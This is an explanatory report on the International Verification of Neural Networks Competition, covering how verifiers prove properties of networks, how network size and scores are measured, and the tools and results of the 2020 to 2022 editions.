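# The scaling record of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), 2020 to 2025

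## What a verifier has to prove, and how the competition counts size and success

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a contest between software tools called verifiers, held every year since 2020. A verifier takes a trained neural network and a precisely stated property, such as that no slight change to a given photograph will change its classification. Within a time limit, it tries either to prove the property or to find a case that breaks it. Research groups enter the tools, and both they and companies propose the networks and properties. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for starting the contest. Neural networks were entering safety-critical applications even though tiny changes to an input can drastically alter their output. Verifiers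 had also become so numerous and specialised that practitioners found it hard to choose between them.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) states the goal as an objective comparison of methods "in terms of scalability and speed". The results are therefore an obvious place to find out how large a network anyone can verify. However, "large" can mean at least six things in the tables, and a score of 100 does not mean that a tool solved everything.

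### The problem and its two answers

In the definition that Brix and colleagues use, a verification problem consists of a network N, a set φ of permitted inputs (the precondition) and a set ψ of acceptable outputs (the postcondition). The verifier has to show that

for every x in φ, N(x) lies in ψ.

Testing cannot establish this, because φ normally contains infinitely many points. A particularly common property is the local robustness of an image classifier. For an image x that the network assigns to class t, φ contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε, the perturbation radius, and ψ contains every output in which t scores higher than all other classes. The verifier must prove nine such comparisons when there are ten classes, and 199 when there are 200. A typical radius is 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Other properties concern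 controllers. For example, the properties for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, restrict the advisories over a range of positions and headings of a second aircraft.

Verifiers work with the same problem turned round, as a search for a counterexample:

there is an x in φ for which N(x) lies outside ψ.

The names of the answers come from solvers for logical formulas. SAT means this second statement is satisfiable, so a counterexample exists and the property is false. UNSAT means no counterexample exists, so the property holds. The competition's specification files also describe the counterexample rather than the property. A file for a robustness property lists the ways the network can fail: class 1 scores at least as high as t, or class 2 does, and so on.

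A SAT answer is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on the proposed counterexample. An UNSAT answer is a claim about infinitely many inputs, and the competition does not yet require a proof that a second program could check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample from the tool that returned SAT. If the counterexample is valid, the UNSAT answers were wrong. A wrong UNSAT answer that no other tool refutes therefore normally counts as correct. Some benchmarks are designed to catch such mistakes. SAT ReLU, for example, consists of synthetic networks built from logical formulas whose answers its proposer already knew.

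The competition counts instances, each of which is one network with one property and one timeout. A benchmark is a set of related instances. Benchmark proposers choose the timeouts, subject to a cap on their sum. A tool solves an instance if it returns the correct answer, SAT or UNSAT, before the timeout. In the results tables, "verified" often means solved in this sense, but elsewhere it refers only to UNSAT answers.

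### A network small enough to verify by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f = a + b.

ReLU(z), the most common activation function in the competition, returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let both inputs range from −1 to 1, and let the property be f ≤ 2.5.

The method that takes the least compute to try is an adversarial attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at some point, steps repeatedly in the direction that makes a violation more likely, and returns to the permitted box whenever a step leaves it. It will find no violation here, but that doesn't prove the property holds, because an attack can miss a violation that exists. For example, if the property were f ≤ 1.5, the point (1, 0) would violate it, with f = 2. But an attack that starts in the quarter of the box where x₁ < −|x₂| would never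 move, because both neurons are off there, so f is flat at 0 and its gradient is zero. Practical attacks therefore restart from many random points, but they can still give only SAT answers.

To prove UNSAT, a verifier needs guaranteed limits on the output. The basic technique is bound propagation, which computes these limits layer by layer. The simplest form uses intervals. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so a and b each lie between 0 and 2, and f lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 exceeds 2.5, this result is inconclusive. The upper bound is loose because it allows a and b to both equal 2, although a = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and b = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

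A linear relaxation keeps track of that dependence. Between −2 and 2 the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Putting both neurons through this inequality gives

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which lowers the limit from 4 to 3. This is still above 2.5, so it does not prove the property. It is not a counterexample either, because there may be no input that produces 3.

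What remains is to split the task into cases, compute bounds for each, and split again wherever the bounds do not suffice. This is branch and bound. Start with neuron a:

- **a off** (x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0). Then f = b ≤ 2, and the case is closed.
- **a on** (x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0). Then f = x₁ + x₂ + b, and relaxing b as before gives f ≤ (3x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 3. The case stays open, so split b as well.
  - **a on, b off.** Then f = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
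  - **a on, b on.** Then f = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

In all three remaining cases f is at most 2, so the property holds and the answer is UNSAT. The true maximum is 2, which f reaches along the whole edge x₁ = 1.

A verifier can also split the input range instead of the neurons, and three pieces are again enough. Cutting x₁ at 0 and 0.5 gives three strips. Interval bounds limit f to 2 on the strip from −1 to 0. Linear relaxations with lines fitted to the narrower ranges limit f to 1.8 on the middle strip and 2.4 on the last.

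A tool that keeps splitting until it has settled every piece is a complete verifier, meaning that with unlimited time it would decide every instance it supports. This works for ReLU networks because a network becomes linear once the state of every neuron is fixed, and the exact maximum of a linear function over such a piece can be computed. An incomplete method stops earlier. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered in 2026, runs PGD, then bound propagation without splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the instance. On the example above, it would get as far as 3 and return "unknown". On ACAS Xu it solved 92 of 186 instances, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in 2025 and 2026, solved all of them. Nine of the instances it left unsolved were SAT, so counterexamples existed that its attack had failed to find. SuperSimple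 ran without a GPU, but its lack of splitting probably matters more on networks with 300 neurons.

α,β-CROWN itself joins the two ingredients of the hand calculation, linear bound propagation and branch and bound, and runs both on graphics processors. It also adjusts the slopes of its relaxing lines by gradient ascent, feeds the conditions from each split back into the bounds, and adds further linear constraints ("cutting planes") to tighten them. SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, returns UNSAT on a quite different basis. It samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports UNSAT if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, and in the terms used above they are failed attacks.

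### Unstable neurons and the number of cases

Both hidden neurons in the example are unstable, meaning that each can be on or off depending on the input within the permitted box. A neuron that is always on or always off within the box is stable, and a verifier can replace it exactly with a linear function. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of states: 4 in the example, about a million for k = 20, and about 10³⁰ for k = 100. The total number of neurons matters less. According to *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), a network of 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, should be much easier to verify than a network of 200 ReLUs that all need it.

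The example needed three cases instead of four because the bound closed the "a off" branch without a split on b. In a deep network, closing one branch this way can remove an enormous number of combinations. Splitting on one neuron can also fix others, which saves more work. If the example also had a neuron c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), c would be unstable over the whole box but off wherever a is off. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents a method based on this observation, which recomputes which neurons are stable in each part of the search.

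Neither saving is guaranteed. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) restates the known result that deciding whether a network's output can reach zero is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. It also proves that deciding whether even a single ReLU is stable is NP-hard. Verifiers instead compute bounds on each neuron's input. If the resulting range does not cross zero, the neuron is stable. If it does, the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable, even when the range crosses zero only because the bounds are loose. The value of k therefore depends partly on how tight the verifier's bounds are.

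### Six measures of size

People usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, meaning the learned weights and biases, but one can also count neurons or layers (the depth). The full input size is how many numbers the network takes in, and the effective input dimension is how many of them the property allows to vary. The perturbation radius sets how far each of these may move. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of parameters and effective input dimension for every benchmark. A selection follows, with the largest share of instances that any one tool solved that year.

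| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters | Effective input dimension, as listed | Best share solved, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 100% |
| cGAN | Image generators joined to a checking network | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 100% |
| TLL Verify Bench | Randomly generated "two-level lattice" networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | Image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% |
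| Collins Aerospace | Convolutional network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 100% |
| ViT | Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft turn advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |

VGGNet16 has the most parameters in the table and ACAS Xu the fewest, while Collins Aerospace has the most inputs and TLL Verify Bench the fewest. Neither order matches the last column, where the vision transformers are hardest with less than a thousandth of VGGNet16's parameters. This is partly because ViT's proposers had removed its easy instances, and partly because a transformer multiplies and normalises quantities that each depend on the input, operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. Collins Aerospace had only six instances, all of them SAT, so the tools only had to find counterexamples and never had to prove anything over its 1.2 million inputs.

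Parameter counts also mislead because they include zeros. To make the lattice networks readable for ordinary tools, their proposer stacked several separate computation paths into one fully connected network, so most entries in the resulting weight matrices are zero. Depth matters because each layer's relaxation builds on the previous layer's, so slack accumulates. How much accumulates depends on how many neurons are unstable. Relusplitter, a benchmark generator from George Mason University, isolates this effect. It takes an existing instance and rewrites the network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to verify.

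Input splitting works better when the effective input dimension is low. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 pieces, while halving each of 3,072 inputs gives a number of pieces more than 900 digits long. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Even a very large network can have a low effective input dimension. In cGAN, five numbers control a whole generated image, so the verifier only has to account for the effects of varying those five numbers.

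The published column is only a rough guide to this quantity. For VGGNet16 it gives the maximum, but the properties perturb anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. For Collins RUL CNN, which predicts the wear of aircraft parts, it gives 400 to 800, but the robustness properties perturb between 2 and 16 inputs. The entry for the object detector Yolo, 1 to 308, duplicates that of an unrelated benchmark and cannot be right, because the properties perturb an image of 52 by 52 pixels in three colours. The number of dimensions also depends on how a property is encoded. In MetaRoom, a camera moves along or turns about one axis, which a single number can describe, but the specifications give every pixel its own range and so have 5,376 dimensions.

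The perturbation radius is the least like a measure of size. The box in the worked example is the ball of radius ε = 1 around (0, 0). For a general ε, the interval bound is 4ε, the relaxation bound is 3ε and the true maximum is 2ε, so the effort needed to settle whether f ≤ 2.5 depends on ε.

| Radius ε | What settles f ≤ 2.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.625 | Interval bounds | UNSAT |
| 0.625 to about 0.83 | Linear relaxation | UNSAT |
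| about 0.83 to 1.25 | Splitting into cases | UNSAT |
| above 1.25 | The single point (ε, 0) | SAT |

Instances are hardest when the radius is just below the one at which the property fails, and easier at smaller or larger radii. Radius is an even less reliable guide to difficulty when comparing different networks. For the 2026 benchmark Challenging Certified Training, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of several networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two of the networks shared a convolutional design, CNN-7, but were trained separately to be robust at different radii. The tool timed out in 6.58% of cases on the one trained and tested at radius 2/255, and in only 1.34% on the one trained and tested at 8/255. The 8/255 network also classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly, against 84% for the other, which presumably made many of its properties trivial to refute.

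### What a score of 100 means

Under the present rules, which Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues give in the same form, a tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, SAT or UNSAT, loses 150 for each wrong one, and gets 0 for a timeout, a crash or "unknown". For each benchmark,

points = 10 × correct answers − 150 × wrong answers

benchmark score = 100 × points ÷ the highest points of any tool on that benchmark.

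A negative total appears as 0 in the results tables. The overall score is the sum of the benchmark scores. Suppose three tools run on a benchmark of 100 instances.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 60 | 400 | 100.0 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 70 | 300 | 75.0 |
| C | 45 | 1 | 54 | 300 | 75.0 |

A score of 100 means that a tool did best among those entered. Tool A scores 100 with 60 instances unsolved, even though tool C solved more. If a fourth tool enters and solves 80 instances without error, A drops to 50 and the other two to 37.5, although all three give the same answers as before.

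This happened in 2026 on Challenging Certified Training, where α,β-CROWN scored 100.0 after solving 38 of 60 instances. Penalties can affect scores just as much, because one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT from George Mason University solved 963 of 1,080 instances that year but scored 0 because the organisers counted 86 of its answers as incorrect.

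Every benchmark carries the same weight, so an instance counts for more in a small benchmark than in a large one. In 2026 the best tools solved all 12 instances of cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for controllers, and all 1,080 of safeNLP. One cersyve instance was therefore worth 8.3 points of overall score, and one safeNLP instance was worth 0.09. Early editions used different scoring rules. In 2021, for example, an instance that a simple attack could refute earned 1 point instead of 10, and the two fastest tools on each instance received a bonus.

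The share of instances solved is the better figure for questions of scale, though it still depends on which answers are judged correct. In 2025 the organisers scored everything twice, once accepting only counterexamples that break the property exactly and once allowing an error of one millionth, because they had found that the same counterexample can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. On CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with 200 instances, α,β-CROWN solved 129 under both rules. Under the exact rule it scored 67.9, because NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, received credit for 190 UNSAT answers. α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 SAT answers under the same rule, so at least 19 instances earned points for opposite answers. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers became errors, its score fell to 0, and α,β-CROWN's rose to 100.0. The 2026 rules still allow opposite answers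 to earn points in borderline cases. A counterexample whose output misses the violation by no more than one ten-thousandth earns full points but does not count against a tool that returned UNSAT.

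## 2020 and 2021: from small classifiers on the teams' own machines to a common test

The first VNN-COMP, in July 2020, had no winner. In the call for participation on the VNN-COMP website, the organisers described a friendly competition without rankings, meant mainly for sharing and standardising benchmarks in a young field. Bak (2020), in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, lists 18 teams that had planned to take part before the COVID-19 pandemic. Eight submitted results.

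Each team ran its own tool on its own hardware and reported its own results. According to Brix and colleagues, the machines had between 4 and 40 CPUs and between 16 and 756 GB of memory, and no team used a GPU. There were five benchmarks, and only one team entered them all:

- ACAS Xu, the aircraft controllers
- fully connected ReLU networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixels
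- fully connected MNIST networks with sigmoid and tanh, two smooth activation functions, in place of ReLU
- convolutional networks for MNIST
- convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes

The largest inputs were CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values each. The size of the largest network is less certain. Brix and colleagues give 855,600 parameters, but *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), which describes the method behind Oxford's OVAL verifier, gives layer sizes that imply about 2.1 million parameters for each of two CIFAR-10 networks from the competition. The developers of these two networks had trained one for robustness at radius 2/255 and the other at 8/255. The OVAL team's CIFAR-10 instances instead had a separate radius for each image.

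SAIL (2020), the Imperial College London group that entered the verifiers Venus and VeriNet, reported that both were among the top performers on several benchmarks. Little else can be concluded from the 2020 results, because some machines had up to ten times as many processors as others, so the number of instances a tool solved depended on the machine as well as the method. Brix and colleagues say the reported results are not comparable.

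### ACAS Xu and the star-set method

Almost every later edition refers back to ACAS Xu, a benchmark from 2020. The original collision-avoidance system stored its advice in a lookup table of several gigabytes, which its developers compressed into 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network gives a score to each of five advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

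The benchmark has ten properties. Property 3, for example, concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its precondition requires a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.1 radians (nearly opposite), and both speeds above a minimum. A counterexample is any such situation in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest output, which means the system recommends no turn. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 to one network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances.

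When researchers first attempted these instances in 2017, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of neuron states, but far fewer occur, which is why an exact method can work.

nnenum, Stanley Bak's tool from Stony Brook University, is such a method. It follows the whole input region through the network as a star set, a set of points of the form

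c + t₁v₁ + … + tₘvₘ, where the numbers t₁, …, tₘ satisfy a list of linear constraints.

A layer's weights and biases change only the centre c and the directions v, so the tool can compute the new set exactly with a matrix multiplication. At an unstable ReLU, it splits the set in two, adding the constraint that the neuron's input is at least 0 to one part and the opposite constraint to the other. In the two-neuron network of the first section, this splits the box −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1 into four sets. The tool then finds the exact maximum of f on each set with linear programming (LP), a standard technique for maximising a linear function under linear constraints. The maximum is 0 on the set where both neurons are off and 2 on the other three. These values have no slack because the tool uses no relaxation.

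The running time depends on the number of sets and on the LPs. Bak found that the tool spent most of its time solving two LPs per neuron to obtain lower and upper limits. But the decision to split a set depends only on whether the neuron's input can take both signs. Running the network on one point from the set shows that one sign occurs, so a single LP is enough to test for the other. nnenum also encloses each set in a zonotope, a simpler shape whose limits can be computed with sums, and skips the LP when these limits determine the neuron's state. Whenever it splits a set, it shrinks the zonotope to match. It can also relax a neuron instead of splitting the set, which reduces the number of sets but reintroduces some slack.

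### Nine benchmarks on equal-cost machines

The 2021 organisers removed most of the obstacles to comparing tools. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports on twelve teams, whose tools all had to read networks in ONNX format and properties in VNN-LIB format. The organisers ran every tool themselves on Amazon's cloud. Each team chose between two machines that cost about three dollars an hour. One had 48 virtual processors and 384 GB of memory, and the other had 8 processors, 61 GB of memory and a V100 GPU.

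The 2021 competition had eight scored benchmarks and an unscored one, CIFAR2020, which combined two of the previous year's CIFAR-10 networks with a larger one. The timeouts within a benchmark could total at most six hours. The last column below gives the most instances that any one tool solved, split into UNSAT and SAT answers.

| Benchmark | Parameters, largest network | Inputs | Radius ε | Instances | Most solved (UNSAT + SAT) |
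|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | set by each property | 186 | 185 (138 + 47), four tools |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 120,000 | 3,072 | 1/255, 2/255 | 72 | 58 (58 + 0), α,β-CROWN |
| CIFAR2020 (unscored) | 2.4 million | 3,072 | 2/255, 8/255 | up to 300 | 190 (148 + 42), α,β-CROWN |
| ERAN | 440,000 | 784 | 0.012, 0.015 | 72 | 61 (60 + 1), α,β-CROWN |
| Marabou CIFAR-10 | 330,000 | 3,072 | 0.012, 0.024 | up to 72 | 53 (1 + 52), α,β-CROWN; 53 (0 + 53), OVAL |
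| MNIST FC | 530,000 | 784 | 0.03, 0.05 | 90 | 70 (49 + 21), α,β-CROWN |
| NN4Sys | 42 million, mostly zeros | 1 | intervals of keys | at least 75 | 75 (70 + 5), α,β-CROWN |
| OVAL21 | 210,000 | 3,072 | one per image, up to 16/255 | 30 | 14 (12 + 2), OVAL and α,β-CROWN |
| VeriVITAL | 12,000 | 784 | 0.004, 0.02, 0.04 | 60 | 60 (53 + 7), α,β-CROWN |

The parameter counts in the table are approximate. Bak and colleagues list a size for the largest network in each benchmark, but these sizes match file sizes rather than parameter counts. For ACAS Xu they give 54.6k, roughly four bytes for each of 13,305 parameters. Most of the counts in the table are therefore the listed size divided by four. The NN4Sys count is the listed size divided by eight, which agrees with the 42,059,431 parameters in the comparison by Brix and colleagues.

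By that count, the largest network grew about twentyfold or fiftyfold in a year, depending on which 2020 figure is right. The growth comes entirely from NN4Sys, whose networks are learned database indexes that take a single input, a key, and predict where its record is stored. A learned index can return an arbitrary position for a key that is not in the database, so the properties require the prediction error to stay within a limit over whole intervals of keys. In the original design, a switch selects a second-stage network based on the first stage's prediction. Verifiers could not handle the switch, so the proposers merged everything into one network with hand-built layers. ONNX had no direct way to store sparse matrices, so the files also contain the zeros. The larger networks take up 336.5 MB each, or 0.79 MB when zipped.

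The CIFAR-10 ResNet benchmark, with about 120,000 parameters, was a harder test. Many verifiers were written for plain sequences of layers and could not process residual networks, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. Only four tools solved any of the benchmark's instances. Its two networks have 6,244 and 14,436 ReLUs. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, first ran plain bound propagation on both networks. At radius 2/255, this method proved robustness for 26.88% of images on the smaller network but only 0.24% on the larger one, so the team used 1/255 for the larger one. The team also discarded every image on which a PGD attack succeeded, and no tool found a counterexample for any of the 72 that remained.

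On Marabou CIFAR-10, in contrast, almost every solved instance was SAT, and only one tool returned an UNSAT answer, for one instance. The largest network has 10,528 ReLUs, and the benchmark's proposers trained it without any measures for robustness. The 53 solved instances are therefore evidence about searching for counterexamples on networks of this size, but they provide almost no evidence about proofs.

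Bak and colleagues saw significant progress since 2020 on ACAS Xu and CIFAR2020, but could not tell how much of the speed-up came from better algorithms and how much from better hardware.

### How α,β-CROWN works

α,β-CROWN, a new entry from researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia and UCLA, won in 2021. It scored 779.7 out of a possible 800 and solved 766 instances, of which 589 were UNSAT. It is named after its bound propagation method, CROWN, and the two sets of adjustable numbers it uses, α and β.

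**Backward linear bounds.** Suppose the tool already knows that the input z of an unstable neuron lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Two straight lines then enclose the neuron's output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

To find a lower limit on the network's output, CROWN starts at the last layer and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines, the lower line if the neuron has a positive coefficient in the current expression and the upper line if it has a negative one. It then writes each z in terms of the layer before and repeats the step. When it reaches the inputs, it has a single linear function w·x + k that never exceeds the true output. Over a box with centre x⁰ and radius ε, the minimum of this function is

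w·x⁰ − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) + k.

The calculation takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training and uses the same matrix operations, so it suits a GPU. CROWN computes l and u for each neuron the same way, by treating that neuron as the output of a shorter network.

**Optimised slopes (α).** The two-neuron example shows why the slope matters. Take the same network, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), but let the property be f ≥ −0.5. It obviously holds, since neither term can be negative. Plain CROWN fixes each slope by a simple rule: 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and 0 otherwise. Here u = 2 and l = −2, so both slopes are 1, and the lower limit is

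f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≥ −2,

which does not prove the property. With slopes α₁ and α₂ left open, the limit is −|α₁ + α₂| − |α₁ − α₂|. Gradient ascent raises it by moving both slopes towards 0, where it gives f ≥ 0 and settles the instance without any splitting. Interval bounds would do as well in so small a network, but in a deep one the best slope for each neuron depends on all the others. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the tool can stop the ascent at any time without risking a false proof. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this step as a way to speed up branch and bound, and reported speed-ups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time. α,β-CROWN also optimises the slopes behind l and u in the earlier layers.

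**Split constraints (β).** When branch and bound fixes a neuron as "on", the tool replaces its ReLU with z itself. This is correct only where z ≥ 0, but CROWN minimises over the whole box. In the branch of the example where both neurons are on, f equals 2x₁, and CROWN again returns −2. It finds that minimum at points such as (−1, 0), which are outside the branch because both neurons are off there. Earlier verifiers passed the constraints to an LP solver, which is slow and does not run well in parallel.

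Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the constraints into the bound itself, with a multiplier β for each split neuron. Inside the branch both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are at least 0, so subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only lower the value:

f ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂), for β₁, β₂ ≥ 0.

Setting both multipliers to 0 gives the old limit, −2, while setting both to 1 makes the right-hand side 0 everywhere in the box, so f ≥ 0. For a neuron fixed as "off", the term has the opposite sign. In deeper layers, the tool adds each β to its neuron's coefficient when the backward pass reaches that neuron. Gradient ascent then adjusts all the α and β values together, and as with α, any permitted values give a valid limit. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, branch and bound with this method ran up to three orders of magnitude faster than versions that used LP solvers. When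 they optimised the earlier layers too, the limits were generally tighter than those from LP.

In the last step, **batched branch and bound**, the tool selects a batch of unsettled branches, splits one neuron in each, and computes bounds for all the resulting branches together on the GPU.

The competition entry also used the CPU to run Gurobi on the MNIST FC, ERAN, Marabou CIFAR-10 and VeriVITAL benchmarks. Gurobi is a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs (MIPs), which are LPs where some variables must be whole numbers. A MIP can represent the on or off state of each ReLU exactly. The tool computed the tightest possible l and u for as many neurons as time allowed, and used optimised slopes for the rest.

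The ResNet benchmark shows roughly how much all this adds to plain CROWN. In the proposers' tests, plain CROWN proved robustness for about half of the images that survived PGD on the smaller network, and for a third on the larger one. At those rates, it should have been able to prove about 32 of the 72 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 58.

### VeriNet, ERAN, OVAL and nnenum

The next three tools also combined linear relaxations with some way of making them more precise, but they spent their time differently.

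VeriNet came second with 705.0 points and solved 717 instances. It uses symbolic interval propagation to bound each neuron with linear functions of the inputs, then passes these bounds to an LP solver. If the LP is inconclusive, VeriNet splits a neuron, which it chooses by estimating how the split will affect the output directly and how it will tighten the relaxations in later layers. VeriNet supported every benchmark and was the only one of the top four tools that ran without a GPU. On ResNet, it proved 48 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 58. Bak and colleagues conclude that GPU tools generally did better, but VeriNet's result suggests that wide support and a good choice of splits mattered almost as much.

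OVAL's method was the closest to the winner's, because its competition entry also used β-CROWN for bounds, with a tighter but slower relaxation for difficult properties. Its own contribution was its branching method, which shortlists two neurons per layer with a quick score, computes fast bounds for both outcomes of splitting each candidate, and picks the one whose worse outcome is best. To save time, it computes l and u for the inner neurons only once, before any splitting. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* reports that this is worthwhile despite the looser bounds, because the tool can examine more branches. Its experiments used batches of 100 to 1,600 subproblems. OVAL scored highest on OVAL21, its own benchmark, and on CIFAR2020, where it was fastest on most instances, but it scored nothing on ResNet because it did not support residual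 networks. It averaged 83.1 over the seven scored benchmarks it entered, compared with ERAN's 80.4 over eight.

ERAN, from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, relied more on tight relaxations than on splitting. It relaxes several neurons jointly, which captures dependencies that separate lines miss. In the two-neuron example, a joint relaxation can include the constraint a + b ≤ 2, which immediately proves f ≤ 2.5. On some benchmarks ERAN ran as an incomplete verifier, trying PGD first and then a series of increasingly precise relaxations, and it could stop without an answer before the timeout. It was also the only entry to account for every rounding error in its arithmetic until the LP solver took over. This protects against false proofs, but according to Bak and colleagues it can take up to 64 times as long as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. ERAN's lower counts therefore partly reflect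 a stricter standard of proof.

nnenum did best on ACAS Xu. Four tools solved 185 of the 186 instances there within the timeout of 116 seconds, and nnenum was the fastest of them. On one instance of property 2 it needed 6.4 seconds, against 41.1 for VeriNet, 62.5 for OVAL and 64.8 for α,β-CROWN, while ERAN timed out. With five inputs and 300 neurons, following exact sets is cheaper than repeatedly tightening approximate bounds. The advantage disappeared on larger problems. nnenum solved 47 instances of MNIST FC to α,β-CROWN's 70, 75 of CIFAR2020 to its 190, and 3 of OVAL21 to its 14.

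### Speed bonuses, disputed answers and third place

The organisers gave third place to both ERAN and OVAL because their order depended on details of the scoring. In 2021 the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points, compared with 150 now. The fastest tool on an instance received 2 extra points and the second fastest received 1. The scoring counted times under one second as one second and ignored differences below 0.2 seconds. On ACAS Xu, nnenum scored 100.0 and α,β-CROWN scored 90.7, a difference due entirely to these bonuses.

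Loading software and acquiring a GPU can take longer than solving an easy instance, so the organisers measured each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and subtracted it. ERAN started in 3.7 seconds on the CPU, which it used for two benchmarks, and in 7.1 seconds on the GPU, which it used for the others. The organisers first subtracted the shorter time from all of ERAN's runs, which made every GPU run appear 3.4 seconds too slow. OVAL scored 582.0 points under that method and ERAN scored 581.1. When the organisers instead subtracted the start-up time for the mode each run used, ERAN's score rose to 643.4, although it had solved no more instances, and OVAL's fell slightly to 581.8.

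Under the single correction, the treatment of contradictory answers could also reverse the order. Tools did not have to supply their counterexamples in 2021, so the organisers often could not check which tool was right. They considered two methods. In a majority vote, the answer that most tools gave counts as correct. Under "odd one out", a tool counts as wrong only if it alone contradicts all the others, and if just two tools answer and disagree, the instance does not count. Brix and colleagues mention only the majority vote, but the scores for individual benchmarks in the 2021 report use odd one out. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that neither method establishes which answer is correct, since the outvoted tool may have been right.

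The scoring could also leave many answers unchecked. NNV, the Vanderbilt tool, gave 153 UNSAT answers across the competition and no SAT answers. On VeriVITAL it answered UNSAT on all 60 instances and received credit for 53; the other tools had found counterexamples for the remaining 7. On OVAL21 it received credit for 16 UNSAT answers, more than any other tool, but two more counted as errors. The table above therefore omits these 16.

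The rule that gave only 1 point for easily refuted properties may also have affected third place, though Bak and colleagues do not name it as a factor. It affected only 31 scored instances, 28 of them in ACAS Xu, and ERAN and OVAL both solved all 28. If each of those had been worth 10 points, ERAN's ACAS Xu score would have risen from 78.8 to 81.3 and OVAL's from 93.9 to 94.6. ERAN's gain would have been 1.8 points larger than OVAL's, which is more than the 0.9 points between them under the single correction.

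Errors had a much larger effect lower in the ranking. Marabou, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Stanford, gave 26 wrong answers, all on VeriVITAL, where it scored 0 despite 34 correct ones. The first places on individual benchmarks were not all settled by the workshop either. On 19 July, the day of the presentation, SAIL's *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award* (2021) named VeriNet the best tool on MNIST FC, but the final report puts α,β-CROWN first there, with 70 solved instances to VeriNet's 60.

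## 2022: a network with 138 million parameters

In 2022 the organisers required a counterexample with every SAT answer, which settled most of the contradictions that had complicated the previous year's ranking. When tools disagreed, a tool that had answered SAT without a valid counterexample lost 100 points, the penalty for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one answer counted as wrong under this rule because it found a genuine counterexample on an instance of Collins RUL CNN but did not save it to a file.

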